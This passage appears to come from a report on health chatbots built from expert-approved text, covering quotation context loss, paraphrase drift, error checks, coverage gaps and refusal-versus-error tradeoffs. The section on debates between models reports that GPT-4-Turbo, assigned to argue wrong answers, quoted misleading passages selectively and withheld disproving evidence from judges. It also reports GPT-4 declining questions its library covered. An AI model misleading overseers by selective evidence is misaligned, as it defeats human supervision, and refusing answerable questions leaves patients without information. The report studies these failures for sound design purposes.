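|---|---|
| Who can take this medicine | "Adults and children aged 10 and over can take these tablets." |
| Dose for adults | "Take two tablets up to four times in 24 hours." |
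| Dose for children aged 10 and 11 | "Give one tablet up to four times in 24 hours." |

A parent asks whether a 10-year-old can have the tablets, and how many. The system quotes the sentence about who can take them, followed by "Take two tablets up to four times in 24 hours." Both quotations are exact and come from an approved source, and the system has added no connecting words. But the parent will naturally read the second sentence as applying to the child. Following it would mean up to 4,000 mg a day instead of 2,000 mg.

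The system quoted the dose from the leaflet without the heading that specified whom it was for. String matching cannot detect this omission because it compares each quotation with the source separately. Worledge and colleagues' definition of quotation forbids misrepresenting a passage's original context, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer complies.

The simplest remedy is to make each passage complete before anyone approves it, for example "Adults: take two tablets up to four times in 24 hours." Software can also attach headings automatically. Recski and colleagues did this with section titles, although they did it to improve search. A stricter system could refuse to combine passages from different sections, but this would leave some questions only half answered.

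Experts could also review pairs of passages. A library of 1,000 passages has 499,500 pairs, which would take more than 8,000 hours to read at one minute each. If the passages fall into 50 topics of 20, and the system combines passages only within a topic, only 9,500 pairs need review, which would take about 160 hours. That review is feasible, but it does not cover answers with three or more quotations.

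### Verified quotations in debates between models

A model can also mislead by leaving out a passage that contradicts its answer. Menick and colleagues suggested having a second model look for quotations that count against the first model's claim. Khan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement between November 2023 and January 2024 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than their supervisors.

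Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or another model, saw the arguments but not the story. A program checked each marked quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. In a second arrangement, called "consultancy", a single model with the same quotation tool argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

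| Judge's information | Human judges correct | GPT-4-Turbo judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One model with verified quotations | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing models with verified quotations | 88% | 76% |

Verified quotations were available in both debate and consultancy, so they cannot explain why debate did better. The labels showed whether quoted words were in the story, which stopped a model from inventing a plot to suit its answer, but they did not show what else the story contained. In 74% of the cases where human judges went wrong in consultancies, the cause was their failure to get the key evidence out of a model arguing for the wrong answer. These models often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it.

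Someone reading quotations from a chatbot also hears from only one side, and has the same difficulty noticing what is missing. The error rates don't apply to a health chatbot, though, because nobody instructs it to defend a wrong answer half the time.

Khan and colleagues also varied what the models could show a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The models' own words helped whichever side was wrong, which is a reason to keep connecting text to a minimum. Model judges also sometimes treated unverified quotations as genuine despite their instructions, so deleting a quotation that fails verification is safer than labelling it.

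Debate still depended on the models finding the right passages. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the model defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Unless a source states this outright, a system would have to quote the occupations of every president and leave the reader to draw the conclusion.

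## Rewording approved text, and how the meaning shifts

An exact quotation can be correct but useless to the person who asked. When Worledge and colleagues asked for an explanation of the Episcopal Church's hierarchy for a third-grader, the quoted answer contained the words "bicameral" and "synodical". A paraphrase system can put the same approved passage into words a child knows, but the rewording may change the meaning. String matching cannot detect this change, which is called paraphrase drift.

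### How a rewording system works

As in a quotation system, software first finds the approved passages relevant to the question. It then passes them to a language model with an instruction, for example to rewrite the text for a 12-year-old, keep every fact and add nothing. The instruction makes a faithful version likely, but unlike a prefix tree, it doesn't make any output impossible.

Worledge and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question and an answer made of quotations, and asked it to rewrite the answer. They then used a second prompt to identify the quotations that supported each new sentence. They did not give GPT-4 the longer source texts for the rewrite, so any unsupported claim had to come from the question, the quotations or its training. One quotation described Enrique Dawi only as an Argentine film director and screenwriter. GPT-4's paraphrase added that he "was recognized for his contributions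 to Argentine cinema".

Simplifying the language can also change the meaning. The source on the Episcopal Church mentioned "an emphasis on shared authority". GPT-4's paraphrase turned this into "everyone having a say in how things are run", and the shorter entailed version said the members work together "to make sure everyone agrees". Shared authority doesn't require everyone to agree, because members can settle disagreements by vote.

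### Five shifts in one sentence

Suppose experts have approved this invented sentence in a leaflet for a pain-relief gel: "Adults with knee arthritis can try this gel for up to 14 days if paracetamol has not helped." The table gives five faulty rewordings.

| Shift | Reworded sentence | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | Adults with knee arthritis can try this gel for up to 14 days. | Readers may skip paracetamol |
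| Widened claim | People with arthritis can try this gel for up to 14 days if paracetamol has not helped. | Now covers children and other joints |
| Changed strength | Adults with knee arthritis should use this gel for up to 14 days if paracetamol has not helped. | An option has become a recommendation |
| Added fact | Adults with knee arthritis can try this gel for up to 14 days if paracetamol has not helped, and it is safe with blood thinners. | The last clause comes from the model's training |
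| Merged sources | Adults with knee arthritis can try this gel for up to 28 days if paracetamol has not helped. | The 28 days come from the approved leaflet for a weaker gel |

All five are fluent, and a reader without the original has no reason to doubt them. The merged version is especially hard to catch because experts approved the number, but for a different product.

Real models make the same kinds of change. In the diabetes answer from Worledge and colleagues, the source recommended a blood test at least twice a year or as often as the doctor advises. GPT-4's entailed version kept "at least twice a year" and dropped the doctor's discretion. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports a case of widening that involves the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses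 controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that the conclusion had not made. In another case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" into the statement that the diet "should be considered".

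*When Less is More* (2026), a study of models that compress a text and then reconstruct it, also tests for three types beyond these five: items missing from lists, swapped roles (who did what to whom) and reversed cause and effect.

### Ways to measure drift

The most direct test is whether the approved text, A, and the paraphrase, P, imply each other. In all five rewordings in the table, A does not imply P. The approved sentence can be true even when it is false that people should use the gel or can use it for 28 days.

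The second half, P ⇒ A, catches omissions. Suppose the leaflet continues with "Do not put it on broken skin" and the paraphrase leaves this out. Everything that remains still follows from the leaflet, so only the second half fails. A small classifier trained on pairs of texts or a large language model can judge both directions, usually by giving each a score.

A second method compares the texts claim by claim. The approved sentence about the gel contains at least four claims: it is for adults, for knee arthritis, for at most 14 days, and only after paracetamol has failed. A program called FActScore splits a text into such small claims and has a model judge whether a reference text supports each one. The score is the share of claims that are supported. The separate judgments show where the meaning shifted, which a single verdict on the whole paragraph does not. But splitting a text can separate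 a condition from the claim it limits, and FActScore on its own checks only the A ⇒ P direction.

*When Less is More* uses a model to write questions whose answers are exact strings in the original text, such as "14 days", and then checks whether the rewritten text still yields those answers. The questions can detect omissions as well as changes, but only if one of them covers the missing part.

Expert reading is slow, but it can establish whether a change in wording matters. One study in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample reported that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Formally this is a wider claim, since it extends a result about some participants to people in general. Both this change and the change from "can" to "should" in the gel example would fail an entailment check, but a cardiologist might readily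 approve the first for a patient leaflet and would probably not approve the second.

### How often the meaning shifts

The human evaluation by Worledge and colleagues comes closest to the case of approved text, because GPT-4 was given the quotations it reworded. Crowd workers judged whether the citations supported every claim in a sentence. They found that 145 of 1,288 paraphrased sentences (11%), 115 of 776 entailed sentences (15%), and 134 of 1,381 quoted sentences (10%) were not fully supported. Most of the 134 quoted sentences failed only because they had no citation, not because their meaning had shifted.

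A better indicator is the share of sentences whose citations supported only some of their claims. Based on the published breakdown, this was about 2.5% of quoted sentences, 6.6% of paraphrased ones and 9.9% of entailed ones. Some of these sentences will just be missing a second citation, so the figures may overstate how often the meaning shifted. They also miss some shifts, because the workers were not asked whether the rewording had left anything out.

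Peters and Chin-Yee measured one kind of drift, the widening of conclusions, on a larger scale. They began in January 2024 with four models, added six newer ones in March 2025, and collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. A summary counted as too broad if, unlike the original, it described a result as true of a whole category, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. The table shows how often the newer models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts were too broad.

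| Model, tested March 2025 | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Across all the models, prompts that forbade inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. A developer therefore can't assume that "add nothing" in a prompt will work, and should test it on the model in use. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut those odds by 76%.

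People did better at the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to draw broad conclusions. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a summary drawing broad conclusions were almost five times those for the specialists.

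These rates overstate how often rewording would shift the meaning of text in an approved library. A summary has to leave things out, whereas a paraphrase is supposed to keep everything, and many of the counted shifts are as slight as the change of tense in the coffee example. Patient leaflets also tend to use the general present tense already, so a paraphrase has less room to broaden their claims.

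Rewording can change how certain a text sounds even when it barely changes the length. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined rewrites within one word of the original's length. When several models rewrote news, about 45–55% of these outputs sounded more certain than their sources. The direction of change varied a lot between models and tasks. If almost every rewrite moves the certainty score a little, about half would go up by chance, so the result is better evidence that rewording changes certainty than that it always increases it. A change in either direction is a problem in medical text, because "may cause" and "causes" call for different decisions.

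Other measurements from 2026 give much lower rates. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard for which models summarise articles from a private collection. An automatic checker then looks for information in the summaries that was not in the articles. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) lists March rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *GPT-5.5 Hallucination Rate* lists 11 May rates of 3.1% for GPT-5.4-nano, 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.8% for a specialised model from Ant Group. Small, cheap models did better than some much more capable ones, so general ability is a poor basis for choosing a model for rewording.

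The gap between 3% and 50% comes largely from what each test counts. Vectara's checker checks for additions. A summary that drops "over 26 weeks" or changes "may" to "is" adds no fact, so it could pass while still failing the tests of Peters and Chin-Yee or *From 'May' to 'Is'*. Readers may also disagree about what such a summary claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret statements without a quantity, such as "the drug improves sleep", in different ways. A model used to check summaries may therefore interpret "improves" differently from a patient.

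Products in everyday use can go wrong in more ways. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how four assistants answered 30 questions about the news. The study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025, using prompts that asked for the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had sources that were missing or did not support the answer, and 20% had serious inaccuracies. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in this study.

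The 45% includes more than rewording errors. These assistants searched the web and wrote freely, and some of their errors were simply out of date, such as naming Francis as pope after his death. But the journalists collected many cases where the source was right and the rewording was wrong. Gemini told users that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, when the new law banned selling and supplying them. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading story. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", when the words in the BBC's article were "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". A string check would have caught this paraphrase.

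Medical answers with citations have a similar weakness. *When fluency outpaces provenance* cites SourceCheckup, an evaluation of whether the sources that models cited supported their medical statements. A working link did not guarantee full support, even when the model had retrieved the sources before answering. The paper separates three questions that readers may confuse: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Approving a library of sources establishes that they exist and partly settles whether they are adequate, but once a model rewords the text, someone must check again that the source supports the claim.

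### How small rates add up

A low error rate per sentence becomes a higher one per answer. If rewording changes the meaning of each sentence with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n sentences contains at least one changed meaning with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For nine sentences, this is about 8.6% when p = 1%. It would be 46% at the 6.6% that Worledge and colleagues' results imply for partly supported paraphrases. To keep it below 1%, the model could change the meaning of no more than about one sentence in 900.

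The estimate of 8.6% assumes that shifts are independent, but a confusing passage may produce several in one answer and none in the next. Such clustering would make the estimate too high. With p at 1%, the share of nine-sentence answers affected could be as low as 1%, if every sentence in those answers shifted, and at most 9%, if no answer had more than one shift.

Errors also build up when a model rewrites its own output. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate short texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news item, slabs fell off a lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000, and the driver had to pay a fine. After ten rounds through Thai with Llama-3.1-8B, the story had become one in which a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock had fallen off it. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation.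 French did much less damage than Thai. In the most complicated chain, with two models and four intermediate languages, the original supported only about 5% of the claims in the text after ten rounds.

Factual accuracy also fell without translation, when Mohamed and colleagues told the models to rephrase 30 news articles over 100 rounds and preserve their full meaning. Stricter prompts helped in the translation test. At a temperature close to zero, Llama lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stayed stable.

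The rates themselves mean little here, because chatbots don't reword a leaflet 100 times and models of seven to nine billion parameters are weak by current standards. The mechanism still matters in a conversation, because a user who writes "simpler, please" and then "now in Thai" may get a rewording of a rewording. The system should work from the approved text each time, instead of from its previous answer.

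### Checking each sentence before release

A developer can run the entailment test on every answer before the user gets it. If a sentence fails, the model can try again, or the software can replace it with the approved sentence. This is an advantage over open generation, which has no approved sentence to fall back on.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of sentences shift in meaning, and that the checker catches 80% of them but also rejects 5% of faithful sentences. This leaves an undetected shift in 0.2% of sentences and reduces the share of nine-sentence answers containing a shift from 8.6% to about 1.8%. However, only one rejection in seven is justified, and more than a third of answers have at least one faithful sentence rejected. If the system replaces that sentence with the approved wording, the user loses only some readability. If it refuses to answer instead, the user loses the whole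 answer.

A developer needs to know the 80% figure and will find it the hardest to establish. Worledge and colleagues also tested a system in which Google's Vertex software looked for citations after GPT-4 had written an answer. In a sample of 193 citations, 34 did not support the sentence they were attached to, and in about two-thirds of those 34 the source only shared keywords with the sentence. A paraphrase nearly always shares keywords with its original, so a checker that relies on keywords will pass "should use this gel" as readily as "can try this gel". A developer can estimate the miss rate by inserting known shifts, such as those in the table, into faithful paraphrases and counting how many the checker passes.

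Checkers also reject supported sentences when the support is split between passages. If one passage names a person's mother and another names the mother's father, together they establish who the person's maternal grandfather is. A program that checks against one passage at a time will find no support for a sentence naming him as the grandfather.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that breaks medical answers into single facts, checks each against source documents and corrects the ones that fail. The answers improved, most of all with smaller models. With larger models, having the model revise its own answer brought similar gains. But an average improvement doesn't measure how many shifts in meaning the checker missed, which someone who wants a guarantee has to know.

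### Dropping claims until an error bound holds

One method does provide a statistical guarantee. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) apply conformal prediction, a technique for setting thresholds from past cases. A program splits an answer into claims and gives each a confidence score, for example based on how often the model repeats the claim when it answers again. The system then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, which is chosen to keep errors below a set limit.

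To set the threshold, people label the claims in a set of past answers as supported or unsupported. Each answer gets a number r, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is supported. Suppose an answer has four claims that score 0.97, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.55, and only the third is unsupported. The answer's r is just above 0.72, so the fourth claim is removed too, even though it is correct.

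Suppose the developer has 99 labelled answers and will accept an unsupported claim in 5% of future answers. The system sorts the 99 values of r and uses the 95th smallest as its threshold. If a new question comes from the same population as the old ones, its r is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 old values, so there is at least a 95% chance that the threshold is high enough. The bound applies to the whole answer, so it does not weaken as sentences are added.

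Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge two limits. The 95% is an average over questions, and the rate for one subject or group of users may be much lower. A library might average 95% with 99% on colds and 75% on drug interactions. The guarantee can also fail if the questions change, as they would after a drug recall or a new outbreak, when many people need correct answers.

The method can also remove warnings from approved content. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that Mohri and Hashimoto count an output as factual if each of its claims follows from the truth. In a paraphrase system, the approved passage would take the place of the truth, which is the A ⇒ P direction again. If "Do not put it on broken skin" gets a low score, the system deletes the warning, and the guarantee still holds because the approved passage supports everything left. A developer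 would have to exempt warnings from deletion, or return the approved text whenever the filter removes anything.

### Approving the rewordings in advance

Rewording the text in advance prevents its meaning from drifting while the service is running. A model drafts several versions of each library entry, experts compare each draft with the original and approve or correct it, and the live system only selects from the approved versions. The vaccine chatbot VIRA similarly had several expert-written replies for each intent.

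A library of 1,000 entries with three reading levels and two lengths needs 6,000 texts. At three minutes each, experts need 300 hours to review them, and each additional language adds about as much again. When the evidence changes, experts have to approve six new versions of an entry instead of one.

Reviewers will also miss some changes in meaning. If 1% of the 6,000 drafts contain one and the experts catch nine in ten, six faulty texts enter the library. Every user who receives one of them gets the same error, which is worse than an occasional slip. But the error stays in the library, where anyone can find it later, and one correction removes it. A live system that changes the meaning in 1% of its rewordings would distort an entry about ten times in 1,000 uses, possibly differently each time, and rereading the library would not reveal these errors.

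Stored versions cannot be tailored to the user's question. A user who asks whether the gel is suitable for a grandmother's hands will get the sentence about adults with knee arthritis, at the right reading level, and has to work out that it doesn't cover hands. As a compromise, Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting the most important information and letting the model write the rest more freely. Experts could mark the sentences to be quoted when they approve the entry. In the gel leaflet, the sentence about the 14 days and paracetamol would always appear word for word, while the model could reword the paragraph on how to open the tube.

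## Questions the approved content does not answer

If a leaflet only discusses using a gel on knees, a faithful rewording can't establish whether the gel is suitable for hands. If nothing in the library covers hands, experts have to write a new entry. But another leaflet may cover them, and the system may have failed to find it, or found it and not used it. The user sees "I don't know" either way. The developer has to find out which happened, because writing a new entry won't fix a faulty search.

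### Six chatbots and 62 questions about cancer

In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) tested six chatbots, three built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and three on its GPT-3.5, with questions that a library covered and questions it did not. For each model, one chatbot drew on that library, the cancer information pages of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review. Another drew on the top ten Google results, and a third had no sources.

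Between May and September 2024, the team put the same 62 questions in Japanese to all six. The answers to 31 of them were on the Center's pages. The other 31 reflected common concerns on Yahoo! Answers, a public question site, and the team confirmed that the Center's pages did not cover them. In each prompt, the team instructed the model to say so if it didn't know the answer.

| Chatbot | Covered questions answered, of 31 | Other questions answered, of 31 | Hallucinations on covered questions | Hallucinations on other questions |
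|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Center's pages | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, Center's pages | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4, Google results | 14 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5, Google results | 28 | 22 | 3 | 11 |
| GPT-4, no sources | 31 | 31 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, no sources | 31 | 31 | 15 | 10 |

The GPT-4 chatbot limited to the Center's pages did not hallucinate, but it left 40 of the 62 questions unanswered. GPT-4 without sources answered all 62 and hallucinated in 23 of its answers. When asked where to get treatment for bile duct cancer in one part of Sapporo, the chatbots without sources listed a hospital that does not exist.

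On questions outside the Center's pages, Google results seem to have helped GPT-4 mainly by making it decline more often. It hallucinated on 6 of these 31 questions, compared with 11 when it had no sources. But it answered only 16 of them, so 38% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 35% without sources. On questions the pages did cover, the answers themselves improved, and 2 of 14 contained a hallucination, compared with 12 of 31 without sources.

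The numbers are so small that even a chatbot that hallucinated in 13% of its answers would have about a one in 20 chance of giving 22 answers without a hallucination. One author graded the responses and consulted a more experienced physician about ambiguous ones, although the abstract describes two independent reviewers. The definition of a hallucination was broad and included unproven claims that might cause medical harm, such as a statement that sugar may make cancer grow. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the 23 errors are a poor guide to what an unrestricted model would do now.

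The GPT-4 chatbot answered 36% of the questions overall, but the researchers chose half the questions to lie outside the library, so this rate can't be used to estimate how many questions from real patients it would answer. The overall rate is the share of questions the library covers multiplied by the share of covered questions the chatbot answers, which here was 0.5 × 0.71. If the library covered 90% of what patients ask, the same chatbot would answer about 64%.

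GPT-4 also declined nine questions that the Center's pages did answer. GPT-3.5 used the same database and answered all but one of the 31 questions, so the search probably returned something useful in most of the nine cases and GPT-4 was too cautious to use it. That doesn't follow if GPT-3.5 was filling gaps from its training. Nishisako and colleagues instead suggest that the search or the structure of the database may have been at fault.

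### How many questions other systems answer

Coverage was also the main weakness of a curated library in a test of much newer models. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 approved expert articles and once from the open web. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs found that the library answers addressed the question in 48.5% of their evaluations, compared with 91.5% for the web answers. Library answers that fell short usually included an acknowledgment of this. The test was hard for the library, however, because its articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and the questions came from the debate before a referendum in August 2026.

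Services with real users have reported higher answer rates. *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes Jennifer, a COVID-19 chatbot that more than 150 volunteer scientists and health professionals created in 2020. The volunteers wrote over 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in six months, and Jennifer answered 76% of the 2,982 questions it received. The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives an answer rate of 88% for a chatbot that draws on published government guidance. The 88% excludes questions outside the chatbot's scope, and neither rate measures how many answers were right.

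CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore, provides the best evidence on why such systems fail to answer. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, analysed 24 weeks of its messages. It replied "I don't know" to 9% of medical questions and 23% of logistical ones. Gaps in the library caused 37.5% of these replies, such as when someone asked for examples of light yoga postures for after surgery. Another 29% came from questions specific to one patient, such as what blood sugar level to maintain, and about 22% from unclear or incomplete questions.

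A bigger library would help only with questions like the one about yoga. Answering a question about one person requires access to that person's records, and CataractBot's designers chose not to connect it to those records for privacy reasons.

### Why coverage grows slowly

Experts usually write entries for the commonest questions first, so each new entry tends to answer fewer questions than the one before. Suppose that users ask 10,000 distinct questions and that the frequency of each is proportional to one over its rank. The second most common question then comes up half as often as the commonest, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. The share of traffic that the k commonest questions account for is

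H(k) / H(10,000), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

H(100) is about 5.19 and H(10,000) about 9.79, so the 100 most common questions make up 53% of traffic. The next 900 add about 23 percentage points, bringing the total to 76%, and the remaining 9,000 add about 24. Users would need the entry at rank 5,000 only about once in every 49,000 questions.

Real demand can be less concentrated than the one-over-rank rule predicts. *What Students Actually Ask* (Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,093 queries to the help system of a large online internship programme in India between May and July 2026. Library entries resolved 871 of them. The ten most used of the 113 entries accounted for 38% of these resolved queries, compared with the 55% predicted by the rule. Thirty entries resolved exactly one query each in nine weeks.

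At least 20% of all queries asked about the progress of something the student had already submitted. Stored answers cannot include this information, and the chatbot resolved only 11 of these 833 queries. Writing more or better answers would not have raised that number much.

### Estimating the questions nobody has asked yet

A developer can estimate how often users will ask something new from a log of what they have already asked. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. If a log contains n messages, and n₁ of them ask something that no other message in the log asks, then

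probability that the next message asks something new ≈ n₁ / n.

The reason is that a message picked at random from the log has probability n₁/n of containing a question that appears in no other message. The next message to arrive has about the same probability of containing a question that is not already in the log.

Suppose a log has 2,000 messages, and 240 of them contain a question that appears only once. About 12% of future messages will then contain a question that isn't in the log. Even if experts wrote a perfect entry for every question in the log, the library could cover only about 88% of future messages.

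The estimated share of messages that ask a new question falls slowly as the log grows. Under the one-over-rank rule with 10,000 questions, about 34% of messages would still ask a new question after the first 2,000 messages, and about 12% after 20,000.

The log must include every message, even those the system failed to answer. In the internship data, 30 of the 870 uses of identifiable library entries were the only use of their entry, so there is an estimated 3.4% chance that the next query resolved from the library will need an entry nobody has used before. That estimate leaves out the nearly four-fifths of queries that the library did not resolve, where most of the gaps would be.

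Someone also has to decide when two messages ask the same thing. If "Can I drink tea before surgery?" and "Can I drink coffee before surgery?" count as different questions, n₁ rises. The method also assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of questions, so it would not have predicted the questions that arrived with COVID-19. And it gives an unanswered question about parking the same weight as one about a drug overdose.

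### Finding answers that are already there

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the library already had answers to queries that staff or other students had answered. They compared the wording of 2,664 such queries with that of queries the library had resolved. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.70, 213 (8.0%) had a match, and 14 of the 15 matches they checked by hand were correct. The share was 13.3% at a threshold of 0.50 and 6.5% at 0.85. The true share may be higher, because comparing words rather than meanings would have missed many paraphrases. However, 45 of the 213 matches were about the progress of a submission, where an old answer may not have helped.

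The researchers found 47 texts that different students had sent in identical wording, and for each text, a library entry resolved some copies but not others.

Some questions also go unanswered because they are unclear, and the system can often solve this by asking what the user means. The Government Digital Service added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat after noticing that some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. The 88% answer rate dates from after this change, but the service does not give an earlier rate. CataractBot could not handle this kind of exchange. Experts sometimes asked for details about an unclear question, but when the patient supplied them, the chatbot said "I don't know" again.

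### Trading refusals against errors

A developer can also get more answers by lowering the threshold at which the system replies, but some of the extra answers will be wrong. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right, W the harm of a wrong answer and R the harm of no answer, with a right answer doing no harm. The expected harm of answering is (1 − p) × W, so the system should answer when

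p > 1 − R/W.

If a wrong answer is three times as bad as no answer, the system should reply whenever it is more than 67% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 95% if a wrong answer is 20 times as bad. The table shows invented results for 1,000 questions at three thresholds, with the harm of no answer set to 1.

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Total harm if W = 3 | Total harm if W = 20 |
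|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 650 | 150 | 200 | 650 | 3,200 |
| Medium | 560 | 50 | 390 | 540 | 1,390 |
| Strict | 400 | 10 | 590 | 620 | 790 |

Moving from the medium to the strict threshold prevents 40 wrong answers and loses 160 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as no answer.

The same arithmetic applies to the two cancer chatbots that used the Center's pages. GPT-3.5 answered eight more questions than GPT-4 but produced two hallucinations. GPT-4 was therefore the better choice if a hallucination is more than four times as bad as no answer, as it may well be in cancer care. With so few questions, one hallucination more or fewer would change that threshold a lot.

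The formula requires p to be a real probability, meaning that answers with a p of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Similarity scores are not probabilities, and a model's stated confidence can be far too high, as Munot found with lists that contained no correct choice. A developer can avoid this problem by having people grade a sample of real answers, filling in a table like the one above, and choosing the threshold with the least total harm.

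### Declining, referring and writing freely

The simplest fallback is to decline to answer, which adds no unapproved text but leaves the user with nothing to act on. In the cancer experiment, only 18 of the 116 non-answers included anything more, such as a suggestion to contact a cancer consultation centre. Adding a referral takes little extra work, because experts can approve one for each subject in advance.

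Unanswered questions are also useful to the people who maintain the library. The university chatbot Marcel sometimes declined to answer because its university's website lacked the information, and *Marcel* (2025) notes that these cases helped to identify what the website should explain better. Jennifer's volunteers regularly exported the unanswered questions so that colleagues could research and write the missing answers.

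Some systems answer the part of a question they can. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot gives a partial answer when it cannot find a complete one, because its developers consider even no answer better than misleading information. A partial answer can also mislead if it doesn't say what is missing. When assessors rated GOV.UK Chat's answers inaccurate, it was often because they covered only part of the user's question.

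Letting the model write freely fills every gap in the library, but those answers lose the library's protection because there is no expert-approved content to check them against. With current models, this may reduce accuracy less than the cancer experiment suggests. When Einarsson and colleagues counted only answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 85% of the web answers and 89% of the library answers factually accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different questions.

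The sources were a bigger problem. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The prompt already listed preferred sites, but in a separate test this list raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. A developer who wants the fallback to use particular sites should therefore restrict the search to them in software, and label the answer so that nobody mistakes it for approved content.

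### Asking an expert

CataractBot, designed by Microsoft Research and the hospital, answers patients' questions immediately and has a doctor check the answers later (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 writes a reply from the hospital's documents in about ten seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has verified it. The patient's doctor receives the question and the reply, and taps "Yes" if the reply is accurate and complete, which changes the question mark to a green tick.

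If the doctor taps "No", the patient sees a red cross and a request to wait. The doctor types a correction in any form, and GPT-4 merges it with the original reply. If the doctor doesn't respond within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. Patient coordinators do the same for logistical questions. Every evening, a senior surgeon decides which corrections to add to the library.

Patients therefore read the first reply before any expert has seen it. Doctors don't see the merged version either, so the green tick can appear on text no doctor has read. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 merged replies and found that all incorporated the correction properly.

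The study included 318 patients and relatives and seven experts. The share of replies that experts judged accurate and complete rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four, as corrections went into the library. But verification took 160 minutes on average. In the earlier, smaller study, a relative pointed out that delayed verification is no use when the question is about eye drops due every two hours.

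Experts also neglected questions that the library could not cover. They left 25% of logistical questions unverified, compared with 1% of medical ones. Many of the unverified logistical questions were repeated questions about the next day's schedule, and answering them would not have saved the coordinators any work later.

More expert input did not always make the library more consistent. One doctor approved a reply saying patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the library, and the chatbot then answered with ten days, two weeks or "10-14 days". In the earlier study, the surgeon in charge of the library approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and three people received it before anyone corrected it.

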